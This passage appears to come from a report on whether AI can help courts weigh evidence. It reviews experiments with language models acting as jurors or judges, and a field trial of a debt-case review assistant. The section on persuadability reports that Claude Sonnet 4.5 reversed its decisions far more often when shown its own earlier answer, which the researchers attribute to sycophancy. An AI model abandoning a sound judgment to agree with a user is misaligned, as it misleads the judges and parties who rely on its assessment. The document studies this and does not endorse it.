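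When the network's result conflicted with the researchers' overall impression of the evidence, they assumed that the network was wrong and planned to correct it, though they acknowledged that their impression might be mistaken. A judge would face the same choice. If she adjusts the numbers until the result matches her view, she can no longer use the network to find her own mistakes, but if she always accepts the result, she may convict someone because of one badly chosen probability.

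For the third level of help, Mackor's research group is working on something quicker, a checklist of questions about common mistakes in probability. The questions might include whether two witnesses have spoken to each other, or whether a DNA report concerns whose DNA it is or how it got there.

### Stories and arguments

On the story-based account, most people weigh evidence by comparing explanations of what happened and asking which is the most coherent, complete and plausible, rather than by multiplying odds. In the car case, one story is that the seller knew about the crash and lied about it on the driveway. Another is that he said only that the car drove like new, and the buyer and his friend came to remember this as a promise after the mechanic found the damage. The second story better explains the invoice in the glovebox, since a liar would probably have removed it, but the first better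 explains the friend's clear memory of the words.

Comparing stories helps a judge avoid looking only for evidence that fits the first explanation she thought of. A language model can easily suggest stories she has not considered. But as van Leeuwen and Hampson point out, the story approach gives the judge no method for weighing evidence that is contradictory or dependent. A false story can also be coherent.

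A judge who uses probabilities can still go wrong if a possible story is left out. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining stories with Bayesian networks, using a simulated crime whose facts were known. Some methods gave wrong answers when the set of stories was incomplete. If the judge compares only an honest seller with a lying one, the calculation will divide the probability between them, even if the seller had in fact forgotten the repair.

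Argument-based accounts divide the reasoning into small steps and look for objections to each one. The American lawyer John Henry Wigmore charted such steps in the early twentieth century. In the car case, one step goes from "the friend says he heard the promise" to "the seller made the promise". The running engine is an objection to that step because it gives a reason to doubt that the friend could hear the seller, though it does not show that the seller kept quiet. If the buyer shows that the engine was off by then, the objection fails.

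Software can track these links and show the judge which objections nobody has answered. This is again the third level. The software cannot determine from the chart alone whether the engine was loud enough to matter.

### Language models that build the structure

Drawing a chart or network by hand takes hours, but language models may be able to do much of the work from the case papers.

*A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reads a description of a case and produces a tree based on Wigmore's charts. The evidence is at the bottom, the fact the court has to decide is at the top, and intermediate facts connect them. The software also writes down the general belief about people or the world that supports a step.

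These written beliefs could be the most useful part for a judge. Shen and colleagues use the example of Edith Thompson, whom an English jury convicted in 1922, along with her younger lover, of murdering her husband. One step in their example is the inference from her secret meetings and letters that she incited the killing, which relies partly on the belief that "older women tend to dominate". A judge who sees this belief written next to the step can ask whether it is true, whereas an ordinary judgment might leave it unstated.

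The software was poor at linking evidence to facts. On 100 test cases from a Chinese database of court judgments, the best system found about 41 per cent of the links that human annotators had marked. Only about 10 per cent of the links it proposed matched theirs, because it tended to connect evidence to facts whether or not the evidence supported them. The system used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

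A newer system, described in *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses recordings and images as well as text. Separate AI agents each investigate one element of a criminal offence, such as whether the victim suffered an injury. Each agent records a finding with the evidence for it, or marks the element as not established. Another agent then applies the law and may rely only on the recorded findings. The system can therefore leave an element unproved when the evidence is too weak, as the burden of proof requires.

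With this structure, a small open model chose the same charge as the real court in 79 per cent of 128 test cases, up from 48 per cent without it. GPT-5.6 reached 89 per cent without the structure, so a stronger model may need it less. Replacing the audio with written descriptions lowered the small model's average score by 24 points, more than removing any other component did. This suggests that much useful evidence can be lost before the software starts reasoning.

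Tu and colleagues measured whether their software agreed with the court's charge and outcome, not whether each finding was true. A system could match the court for the wrong reasons or repeat the court's mistakes. Their software also goes on to produce a sentence for the defendant, which would be the fifth level of help if no judge reconsidered the evidence. A judge could instead stop it after the findings and check each one against the recordings, but she would still be getting advice on what the evidence proved.

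Other projects give the software a smaller role. *CHARLIE* (2026) extracts possible variables from forensic documents so that people can build a probabilistic model later, a task closer to finding and summarising documents. Keppens (2026) uses a language model to explain how a network produced a likelihood ratio. This could help a judge question the figure, if the explanation matches the calculation.

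It is much easier to ask a chatbot directly how likely the seller is to have made the promise, but its answer may not follow Bayes' rule. *AI for Evidential Reasoning*, by van Leeuwen, Scheffers and Verheij, summarises work by Qiao and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o changed its estimates less than Bayes' rule required and gave too much weight to the evidence it had read most recently. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order, so a court could test a chatbot by giving it the invoice before the friend's statement, then starting again with the two reversed. If the answers differ, the order has influenced the result.

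## Experiments in which a language model judges alone

Researchers can test how well a language model weighs evidence by having it decide a case without a judge. They have run several such experiments, but in most they supplied the facts and asked the model only to apply the law. In the two that came closest to fact-finding, the questions were whether a man had fired a gun and whether a teenager had taken part in a robbery.

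Most of the models in the experiments below date from 2024 or 2025. None of the experiments used the strongest public models as of December 2026, which were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

### Expert evidence about a gun

Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, asked GPT-4o to act as a juror. They used the August 2024 version, which GPT-5 and later models have since replaced. In the invented case, a masked robber fires a shot into the floor of a shop. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and find a handgun of the same calibre. A firearms examiner compares the bullet from the shop with bullets test-fired from that gun and tells the court what he concluded.

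GPT-4o had to give a verdict and estimate the probability that the defendant fired the shot. This is fact-finding, because nobody told the model who did it, but it is a simple case, with one witness and nobody to contradict him.

The examiner's conclusion came in seven versions. Half of the runs included a cross-examination in which the examiner admitted relying on personal judgement and claimed never to make mistakes. Half of the runs, both with and without the cross-examination, began with a 2016 report by the US president's science advisers, which criticised firearms comparison as poorly validated and put the rate of false matches as high as 1 in 46. Pompedda and colleagues ran each of the 28 combinations 200 times, for a total of 5,600 verdicts.

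Garrett, Scurich and Crozier gave the same case to human mock jurors in 2020, and 50.4 per cent of them convicted. GPT-4o convicted in 9.4 per cent of runs. Comparing these two rates is misleading because half of GPT-4o's runs included a report that the human jurors did not receive. Nearly all of GPT-4o's guilty verdicts came from runs with neither the report nor the cross-examination. The table gives the conviction rate for those runs separately.

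| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o, all runs | GPT-4o, no report or cross-examination | Human jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 0.3% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Class characteristics in "complete agreement" | 6% | 24% | 55% |
| Match, meaning "more likely than not" the same gun | 10% | 38% | 60% |
| Match, with nothing added | 12% | 49% | 61% |
| Match "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 19% | 73% | 55% |
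| Match, with no other source expected | 19% | 76% | 62% |

GPT-4o convicted more often than people did when the examiner used the two most confident wordings. The phrase "ballistic certainty" adds no measurement to a plain statement that the bullet matched, yet it raised GPT-4o's conviction rate from 49 to 73 per cent, while human jurors who read it convicted slightly less often. GPT-4o was therefore more sensitive than the jurors to the examiner's wording, sometimes without good reason.

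Cross-examination had little effect on the human jurors, but it cut GPT-4o's guilty verdicts from 521 to 4. The scientific report cut them from 524 to 1. In NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts*, Santtila says that models equipped with forensic knowledge could help courts assess scientific evidence that people often misunderstand.

GPT-4o had good reason to acquit in this case. If false matches occur at a rate of 1 in 46, a reported match is at most 46 times more likely if the defendant's gun fired the bullet than if it did not. Suppose a thousand other people nearby owned a gun that could have fired the bullet. Bayes' rule then turns prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 22, a probability of roughly 4 per cent. But the experiment included no case in which the evidence was strong enough to convict despite the criticism, so it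 cannot show whether GPT-4o weighed the examiner's weaknesses or acquitted whenever somebody raised a doubt.

GPT-4o and people differed much less in their probability estimates than in their verdicts. When the examiner reported a match with nothing added, GPT-4o put the chance that the defendant fired the shot at 62 per cent on average, and people put it at 69 per cent. Much of the difference in verdicts may therefore come from how sure each had to be before convicting. When the examiner's result was inconclusive, both still put the chance at about 40 per cent, which seems far too high when the main remaining evidence was that the defendant had a gun of the right calibre.

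GPT-4o also seems to have had little information about the criticisms of firearms evidence until it received the report. In a later check, it correctly answered 56 per cent of 90 true-or-false questions about the report without seeing it, close to the result of guessing, and 93 per cent with it. A court using such a model would get a different answer depending on whether somebody had attached the right document.

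### Chatbots as jurors

On 24 October 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina acted out a robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The students testified without a script, and the organisers converted their testimony to text for the chatbots as the trial went on. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) does not give the chatbots' versions, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have released several newer models since the trial.

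Unlike the firearms case, this one had conflicting witnesses. A 15-year-old white student testified that Henry Justus, a 17-year-old Black student, stood behind him with a "menacing" stare while another student demanded his money. Justus testified that he never moved towards the victim and knew nothing about a robbery.

Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, designed a simulated trial based on a real case in which he had defended a boy. The judge in that case convicted the boy quickly, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. In the simulated trial, ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit.

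The three chatbots acquitted Justus because the prosecution had not proved that he meant to help with the robbery, so they did not have to decide which student was telling the truth. ChatGPT described the record of his intent as "ambiguous". Linna and Linna had warned that a program might skip the burden of proof and pick the most plausible story, but all three chatbots applied the burden. They were less consistent with numbers. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that followed, noticed that models reporting a confidence of about 0.55 had answered "undecided". He said that if 0.55 meant a 55 per cent chance of guilt, the verdict should have been not guilty.

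The acquittal does not show that the real judge was wrong. The students' testimony was not the evidence in the original case, and the chatbots were given it only once. Their three votes were not independent either, because ChatGPT changed its position after reading the others' arguments.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested language models as simulated jurors on a larger set of controversial criminal cases, varying the defendant's background and adding emotional statements. The models' early impressions tended to persist, and the statements could help or harm the defendant. Verdicts also depended on the jurors' ideology or affinity with the defendant, which may partly reflect the juror profiles the researchers had given the models to play. The experiment replaced testimony and cross-examination with a speech by the defendant, so the models had no conflicting witnesses to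 compare.

In the car case from earlier sections, a model that read the buyer's statement first and judged the seller a liar might not revise that early judgment after reading that the seller had left the repair invoice in the glovebox.

### Telling lies from truths

Researchers can test judgements of credibility more directly by collecting statements known to be true or false. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) gave written statements to four models: GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and small versions of Mistral, LLaMA and Qwen, all of which now have successors. Given a simple instruction, the models called too many statements truthful and generally did worse than programs trained for the task. Asking them to reason step by step made the smaller models call too many statements deceptive. The larger models did not make this shift but were not notably more accurate.

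These results suggest that how a judge phrases her request could affect the answer. If she told a small model to think carefully about whether the buyer's friend was lying, the instruction itself might make the model more likely to conclude that he was.

Accuracy also depends on the material. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which AI did only slightly better than chance at detecting lies in hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but reached nearly 80 per cent accuracy on statements from real trials. The 80 per cent figure is useful to a court only if the researchers could reliably tell who had lied. If they relied on the verdicts, the figure measures how often the AI agreed with courts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) adds that signs of lying vary between individuals and cultures, so a system that works on one collection of statements may fail on another.

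In these tests, the model has little or nothing to compare a statement with, whereas a judge can check a friend's testimony against an invoice and a text message. In the "evidence analysis" task of *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests based on the work of Korean courts, the model describes each document and explains what the party wants to prove with it. This is closer to summarising evidence than to weighing it.

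### Cases in which the facts were supplied

The best-known comparisons with professional judges tested how models apply the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The issue on appeal was whether the law required that his help be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

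The judges and GPT-4o received a statement of agreed facts, so neither had to work out what the commander had done. The researchers varied whether the earlier decision in the file supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the commander was remorseful and active in reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions of the case 25 times. It could not take in all the documents at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent.

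When the precedent supported conviction and the commander was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. Overall, the judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic commander and showed no clear tendency to follow the precedent. The precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal.

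Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran see this as a sign that the model judged less well than the professionals, since few people would call students better judges. They also accept that no objective standard shows who decided better.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on other models, the newest being Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Most were still closer to the students, but sympathy influenced some, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed subtle cues because it worked from summaries. That explanation is doubtful, because the details about the commander's character were in the agreed facts and the parties' written arguments, which GPT-4o received in full.

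A second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute and a newer model, GPT-5, released in August 2025. The plaintiff is badly hurt in a car accident, and the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. An earlier judge has found the facts and assessed her losses for pain and similar harm at $750,000. Kansas law would limit that award to $250,000, and Nebraska law would not.

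In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, GPT-4o scored 90, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, scored 50.

The difference between GPT-5 and the judges may be smaller than it looks. In half of the versions, the court sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers treated this as the state where both parties lived, but Posner and Saran think a judge could reasonably choose the other state. Some judges may also have avoided Kansas law because they thought its limit was unjust to a seriously injured woman.

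### Why following the law says little about weighing evidence

A model can follow a precedent because the precedent supplies a rule. Under free evaluation of evidence, no rule sets how much a judge should rely on an invoice from a glovebox or the testimony of a friend who stood near a running engine. GPT-5 might apply the law of misrepresentation perfectly once told that the seller promised the car had never crashed, but that would not help it determine whether he made the promise.

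Applying the law and finding facts also go wrong in different ways. When a judge ignores a precedent, a reader can find the error by comparing her decision with the earlier one. But if she believes the wrong witness, her judgment may follow every rule and still be wrong about what happened.

Ignoring sympathy could also help with finding facts. A judge who feels sorry for the buyer may believe him too readily, and a model unaffected by sympathy would avoid that source of error. But other factors, such as the order of the statements, could still lead the model to accept the wrong person's account.

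The *Silicon Formalism* experiment suggests one way a language model could help with fact-finding, by keeping dates and places straight. Posner and Saran think some judges chose the wrong law because they mixed up where the plaintiff lived at the time of the accident. GPT-5 did not make this mistake. Software with this skill could check a judge's draft for similar errors.

### Skilled advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much the quality of the arguments affects an AI judge's decisions. They chose 15 appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

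Suttle and Lillis tested 20 configurations of AI judge, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-4o and three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates. The judge received a summary of the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half of its cases if the quality of the argument made no difference.

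The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the AI judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. The most extreme result came from a 2025 version of DeepSeek's chat model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models they had in the experiment.

Judges should be open to some persuasion, because hearings would be pointless if arguments could not change their minds. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so their results do not show whether AI judges are easier to sway than human ones. They asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 pairs. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o as the worst advocate, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges were apparently responding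 to something the graduates did not consider important.

A result that depends on the order of the arguments is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order of the two sides reversed. The winner changed in 11 per cent of trials for the most stable AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58 per cent for the least stable, a small version of GPT-5. That small model had seemed the hardest to persuade, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

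In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 per cent of trials when it read only an argument for the opposite result. When it also saw its own earlier decision, as it would in a conversation with a user, the figure rose to 55 per cent. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A chatbot might therefore change its view of a witness when a judge objects, even if its first answer was better.

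All 15 cases were about disputed points of law, with the facts supplied and no agreed right answer. The effect on disputed facts could be smaller, because documents limit what an advocate can plausibly argue. Earlier research that Suttle and Lillis cite also found models harder to persuade on objective questions than on subjective ones. But many factual disputes have no document that settles them. A skilled advocate for the seller would stress the noise of the engine and the number of times the buyer had retold his story, while a buyer without a lawyer might not think to mention that his friend had walked closer.

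The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* reports that the researchers worry people with better lawyers or stronger AI advocates would have a systematic advantage. Human courts have a similar problem. With an AI judge, a court could measure the advantage by keeping the testimony the same, swapping a strong closing argument for a weak one, and counting how often the finding changed.

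### Measuring accuracy when the truth is known

None of the experiments in which a model judged a whole case could show how often it finds the truth. The shop robbery in the firearms experiment was invented, so nobody could check who fired the shot. The mock trial was based on a real encounter that nobody had recorded, with students playing the people involved. The lie-detection tests had known answers, but the model did not have to weigh a full set of evidence.

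Real trials seldom help, because courts rarely learn whether they believed the right witness. There is therefore no reliable accuracy rate for human judges with which to compare a program. Volokh's proposed test, described earlier, would use cases in which conclusive evidence emerged later, but such cases may be unusual. Researchers could avoid this problem by staging the events themselves:

1. They film 200 pretend car sales. In half of them, chosen at random, the seller promises that the car has never crashed. A bystander stands nearby, sometimes next to a running engine.
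2. They offer the buyer and the seller a bonus if a judge later finds in their favour, which gives some of them a reason to lie. The bystander receives a fixed fee, so any errors are more likely to be honest mistakes.
3. Some months later, lawyers who have not seen the film question all three.
4. Trial judges and the program receive the same transcripts and documents. Each estimates the probability that the seller made the promise and then makes a finding. A separate group of judges watches the testimony live.
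5. The researchers compare every answer with the film.

Researchers should count promises wrongly found and promises wrongly rejected separately, because a program that always rejected the claim would be right half the time. They should also score the probabilities with the Brier score, a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily than cautious ones. It is the square of the difference between the estimate and the truth, which counts as 1 if the seller made the promise and 0 if he did not. An estimate of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if he made it and 0.64 if he did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50 per cent would average 0.25.

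Two hundred cases would be enough to detect a large difference. If judges were right 60 per cent of the time and the program 75 per cent, a test with about 150 cases for each would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates were 70 and 75 per cent, the test would need about 1,250 cases for each, or fewer if both judged the same cases.

The researchers could then run the program again with one thing changed, such as the order of the statements, the skill of one side's advocate or the amount of evidence for the promise.

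Simulated witnesses would make larger tests cheaper. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) describes WitnessSim, which generates a witness's answers to a lawyer's questions before trial. A practising lawyer who compared its answers with real ones, without knowing which were which, found the simulated answers more plausible in 30 per cent of exchanges and the real ones in 20 per cent. But plausible answers may not reflect how real people lie or misremember, and a program might be unusually good at detecting lies that another program generated. Researchers would first have to check that programs that do well with simulated witnesses also do well on the filmed sales.

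## An experiment in which people check evidence with AI help

Court rules that allow AI to help with evidence usually require a person to check its output, so it matters how well the person and the software perform together. Tests of a model judging alone cannot measure that. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this combination on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. They designed the software with help from the court's judges and attorneys.

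### Cases that nobody defends

A court can give a default judgment when the defendant never answers the claim. The plaintiff then wins without a trial and may be able to take money from the defendant's wages. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases. The plaintiff in these cases is a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid consumer debts and sues to collect them. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, defendants usually represent themselves and often do not know whether or how to respond, especially if they are unaware that the original lender sold their debt.

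When a defendant doesn't come to court to point out that the amount is wrong or the debt too old, the court has to find such errors itself. As one safeguard, FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* requires a debt buyer to provide business records and a sworn declaration authenticating them before getting a default judgment. Another section, also on FindLaw, bars debt buyers from suing after the time limit has expired.

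The court has little time to check all this. It receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, and an average file has about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend four minutes on each case, in which they must verify more than a dozen requirements.

To find out how many errors get through, the researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment. Three trained law students checked each case separately, taking about 14 minutes on average, and the majority view on each requirement counted as the correct answer. The audit found that:

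- 4 per cent of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim brought too late
- 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount
- 32 per cent had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

If the first figure is typical, the court may grant more than a thousand judgments a year that it should refuse. But 4 per cent of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be half or double that.

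### From document to recommendation

The software, called the Default Assistant, tests seven legal requirements, each of which it divides into smaller questions. One requirement concerns the date of the debtor's last payment, because the debt buyer must sue within four years of it. The first question is whether the complaint, the document that starts the case, gives that date. The software answers it as follows:

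1. It converts the filings, some of which are scanned images, into text and stores them page by page.
2. It retrieves the pages that best match the question.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, picks out the passages needed to answer it. In one example, this was a sentence on page 2 of the complaint giving the date as 4 December 2022.
4. The software looks for each passage in the original filing and copies the exact words. It discards any passage it cannot find, which keeps out invented quotations.
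5. The model writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation citing the passages. The reviewer can open the original page, with the passage highlighted, before giving an answer.

The software also must check whether evidence in a sworn declaration supports the date and whether the debt buyer sued in time. If any answer is no, it flags the whole requirement.

Suppose the complaint says the last payment was on 4 December 2022, but the account statement shows it was on 4 December 2019. A debt buyer who sued in March 2024 would be about three months too late. The complaint looks fine by itself, and the attorney would find the problem only by comparing it with the statement, which might be 40 pages later.

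### What the trial found

Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, which they had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the Default Assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups had the same files and the same list of requirements, but only the group with the assistant saw its recommendations and citations.

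On the average requirement, the students with the assistant were about 94 per cent accurate, compared with about 88 per cent for those without it. This is an increase of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0 per cent in relative terms. They were also 25.9 per cent faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total, although 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792, and the paper does not explain the difference.

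| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's name and address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Every owner of the debt since then | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
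| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Only the first three improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. Checking each of those three requirements involves searching many pages for a particular fact, which is slow to find but quick to confirm once someone points to it. The students hardly needed help with the sworn declaration, which they already judged correctly 97 per cent of the time.

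Accuracy improved least on whether the amount requested matched the complaint, even though students caught 17 of the 18 requests that asked for too much with the assistant, compared with 11 without it. The published rates imply that they also wrongly rejected 18 valid requests instead of 13, which cancelled out most of the gain. For debtors, catching six more inflated requests may well justify five extra queries to debt buyers.

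The opposite happened with the last payment date. With the assistant, the number of valid cases that students wrongly rejected fell from about 42 to 23, while the number of defective cases they caught rose only from 29 to 31, out of 32. Most of the gain would therefore have gone to debt buyers with valid claims. Of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent judgment altogether, students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. The trial is good evidence that the assistant made reviews more accurate, but much weaker evidence that it would stop the wrongful judgments found in the audit.

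### When the assistant was wrong

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice, can lead people to overlook problems the machine fails to flag and to act on its advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both mistakes among people in aviation and similar work. People may miss signs of an error, or they may assume that the system knows better than they do.

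Some of the law students made such mistakes. Students using the Default Assistant caught most of its errors, but students working without it judged more of those same cases correctly. The bad advice therefore misled some students who would probably have reached the right answer alone. This affected only a few cases for each requirement, and the benefit from correct advice outweighed the harm.

The designers included citations partly to reduce this problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had asked 308 people difficult factual questions and shown them a chatbot's answers, some of them wrong. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 78 per cent of participants' final answers agreed with it. Adding an explanation raised this to 83 per cent, so an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Adding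 links to sources, which readers can use to discover the mistake, lowered it to 68 per cent. With both, it was 77 per cent.

Sources help less when people don't open them, and Kim and colleagues' participants opened them only about a quarter of the time. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when they were random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. The Default Assistant makes checking easier by showing the quotation next to the recommendation, but an attorney with four minutes may still take the presence of a quotation as proof.

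Citations also help reviewers catch misreadings more than omissions. If the software cites a statement showing a payment in 2022 but misses a later page showing that the bank reversed it, the recommendation will be wrong even though the quotation is genuine. The reviewer would have to read beyond the highlighted passage to notice. The trial also doesn't show how much the citations helped, because no group received recommendations without them.

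Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their real work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges often override the scores of risk assessment tools. But attorneys who check thousands of files may stop looking closely once they find that the assistant is usually right. A single session with students could not test for this.

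### Highlighting compared with summaries

The form of help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to read three legal complaints and answer detailed questions about them. Some students got a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some got a copy with AI highlighting, some got both, and some got neither. Darker highlighting marked words that had more influence on the summary.

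Students with highlighting alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, about 30 per cent less time than those without AI, who took over 22 minutes. Summaries alone saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 per cent in every group. The students also said how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win, and neither form of help changed their answers.

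Highlighting, like the Default Assistant's citations, directs the reader back to the original document. A one-sentence summary could not contain the details the students needed, so they still had to read the complaint. Nielsen and colleagues collected their data in early 2022, and a longer summary from a current model might be more helpful. They used only complaints for which two lawyers had approved the AI's summary, so their experiment cannot show what readers do when a summary is wrong.

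### From students to a working court

The Default Assistant could be more or less useful to court staff than to the students. Many staff have months of experience with these cases, so they may need less help and be quicker to spot bad advice. But they have much less time per case and, unlike the students, do not normally work from a checklist. The checklist alone may have improved the results of the students who worked without the assistant.

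The students and the court also tend to make opposite mistakes. The students rejected many valid cases, and the assistant helped mainly by reducing those rejections. The court seems to reject too few requests. In a random sample of just over 90, it had refused none on the grounds the researchers examined, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The assistant might therefore catch more wrongful claims in court than in the experiment, if staff act on its warnings.

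Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court. In August, Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reported that the team was piloting and evaluating the assistant there. The study could follow what happens to debtors, which researchers seldom do. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose cases AI had helped to handle.

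Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to groups with or without an AI assistant called JudgeGPT. Districts where more judges had the assistant and training in its use resolved more cases, and appeals did not increase. But the judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The researchers assessed the decisions by appeal rates and writing quality, which are weak measures of whether the judges believed the right witnesses.

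### Whether this kind of checking is weighing evidence

In 2017, before anyone built the Default Assistant, a California committee was designing a form for debt buyers who request default judgment. It had to consider whether a clerk could grant the request or only a judge could. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Practice and Procedure* (2017) records both sides. The state's Attorney General and two public interest organisations argued that only a judge can evaluate the evidence and decide whether a claim is too late. A Los Angeles judge whose court processed about 800 defaults a month replied that clerks already do this kind of review, though complicated cases may need a judge. The committee thought the law could be read either way and left the question to the legislature or the courts.

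The Superior Court of Riverside County suggested that a clerk can verify that the plaintiff says the time limit has not expired, but that only a judicial officer can determine whether it has. The Default Assistant does both kinds of work. Finding a date in the complaint only requires reading, but deciding that an account statement proves the date is a finding of fact, even if it is usually an easy one. The law students who audited the cases agreed every time about whether there was a valid declaration, but only 88 per cent of the time about the last payment date and time limit. Some of those disagreements probably came from oversights, but others may have been about what the documents proved.

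Schwartz, a California judge, argues in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that much of default review is structured checking, which AI could speed up to leave judges more time for questions that "actually require judging". Schwartz wants software to standardise the review but not the final judgment. That division is reasonable for most of the seven requirements. But a recommendation of "Satisfied" on the last payment date implies that the evidence is good enough, which makes it a mild form of the fourth level of help, advice on weight, rather than the third, a checklist. A judge in New South Wales who used the assistant would probably breach that state's guidelines.

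The requirements also leave out a large part of fact-finding. The Debt Collection Lab, a research project, warns that people who sign declarations for debt buyers may have no personal knowledge of the case. A file can therefore contain every required document, with consistent dates and amounts, even though the defendant paid the debt years ago. In the experiment, an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the three law students who had read the file, none of whom knew whether the defendant owed the money.

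If a defendant came to court and testified that she had repaid the lender in cash, the paperwork would still satisfy all seven requirements. The judge would have to decide whether to believe her, as in the dispute over what the car seller said on the driveway. The Default Assistant has no step for deciding whether to believe a witness, and the students never had to choose between two people's accounts.

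## Courts and arbitrators that have used AI on facts

Judges in Los Angeles helped design the Default Assistant for one narrow kind of case. Elsewhere, individual judges have asked a general-purpose chatbot questions while deciding a dispute. In at least one criminal case, the parties learned that the judge had done this only when they read the judgment.

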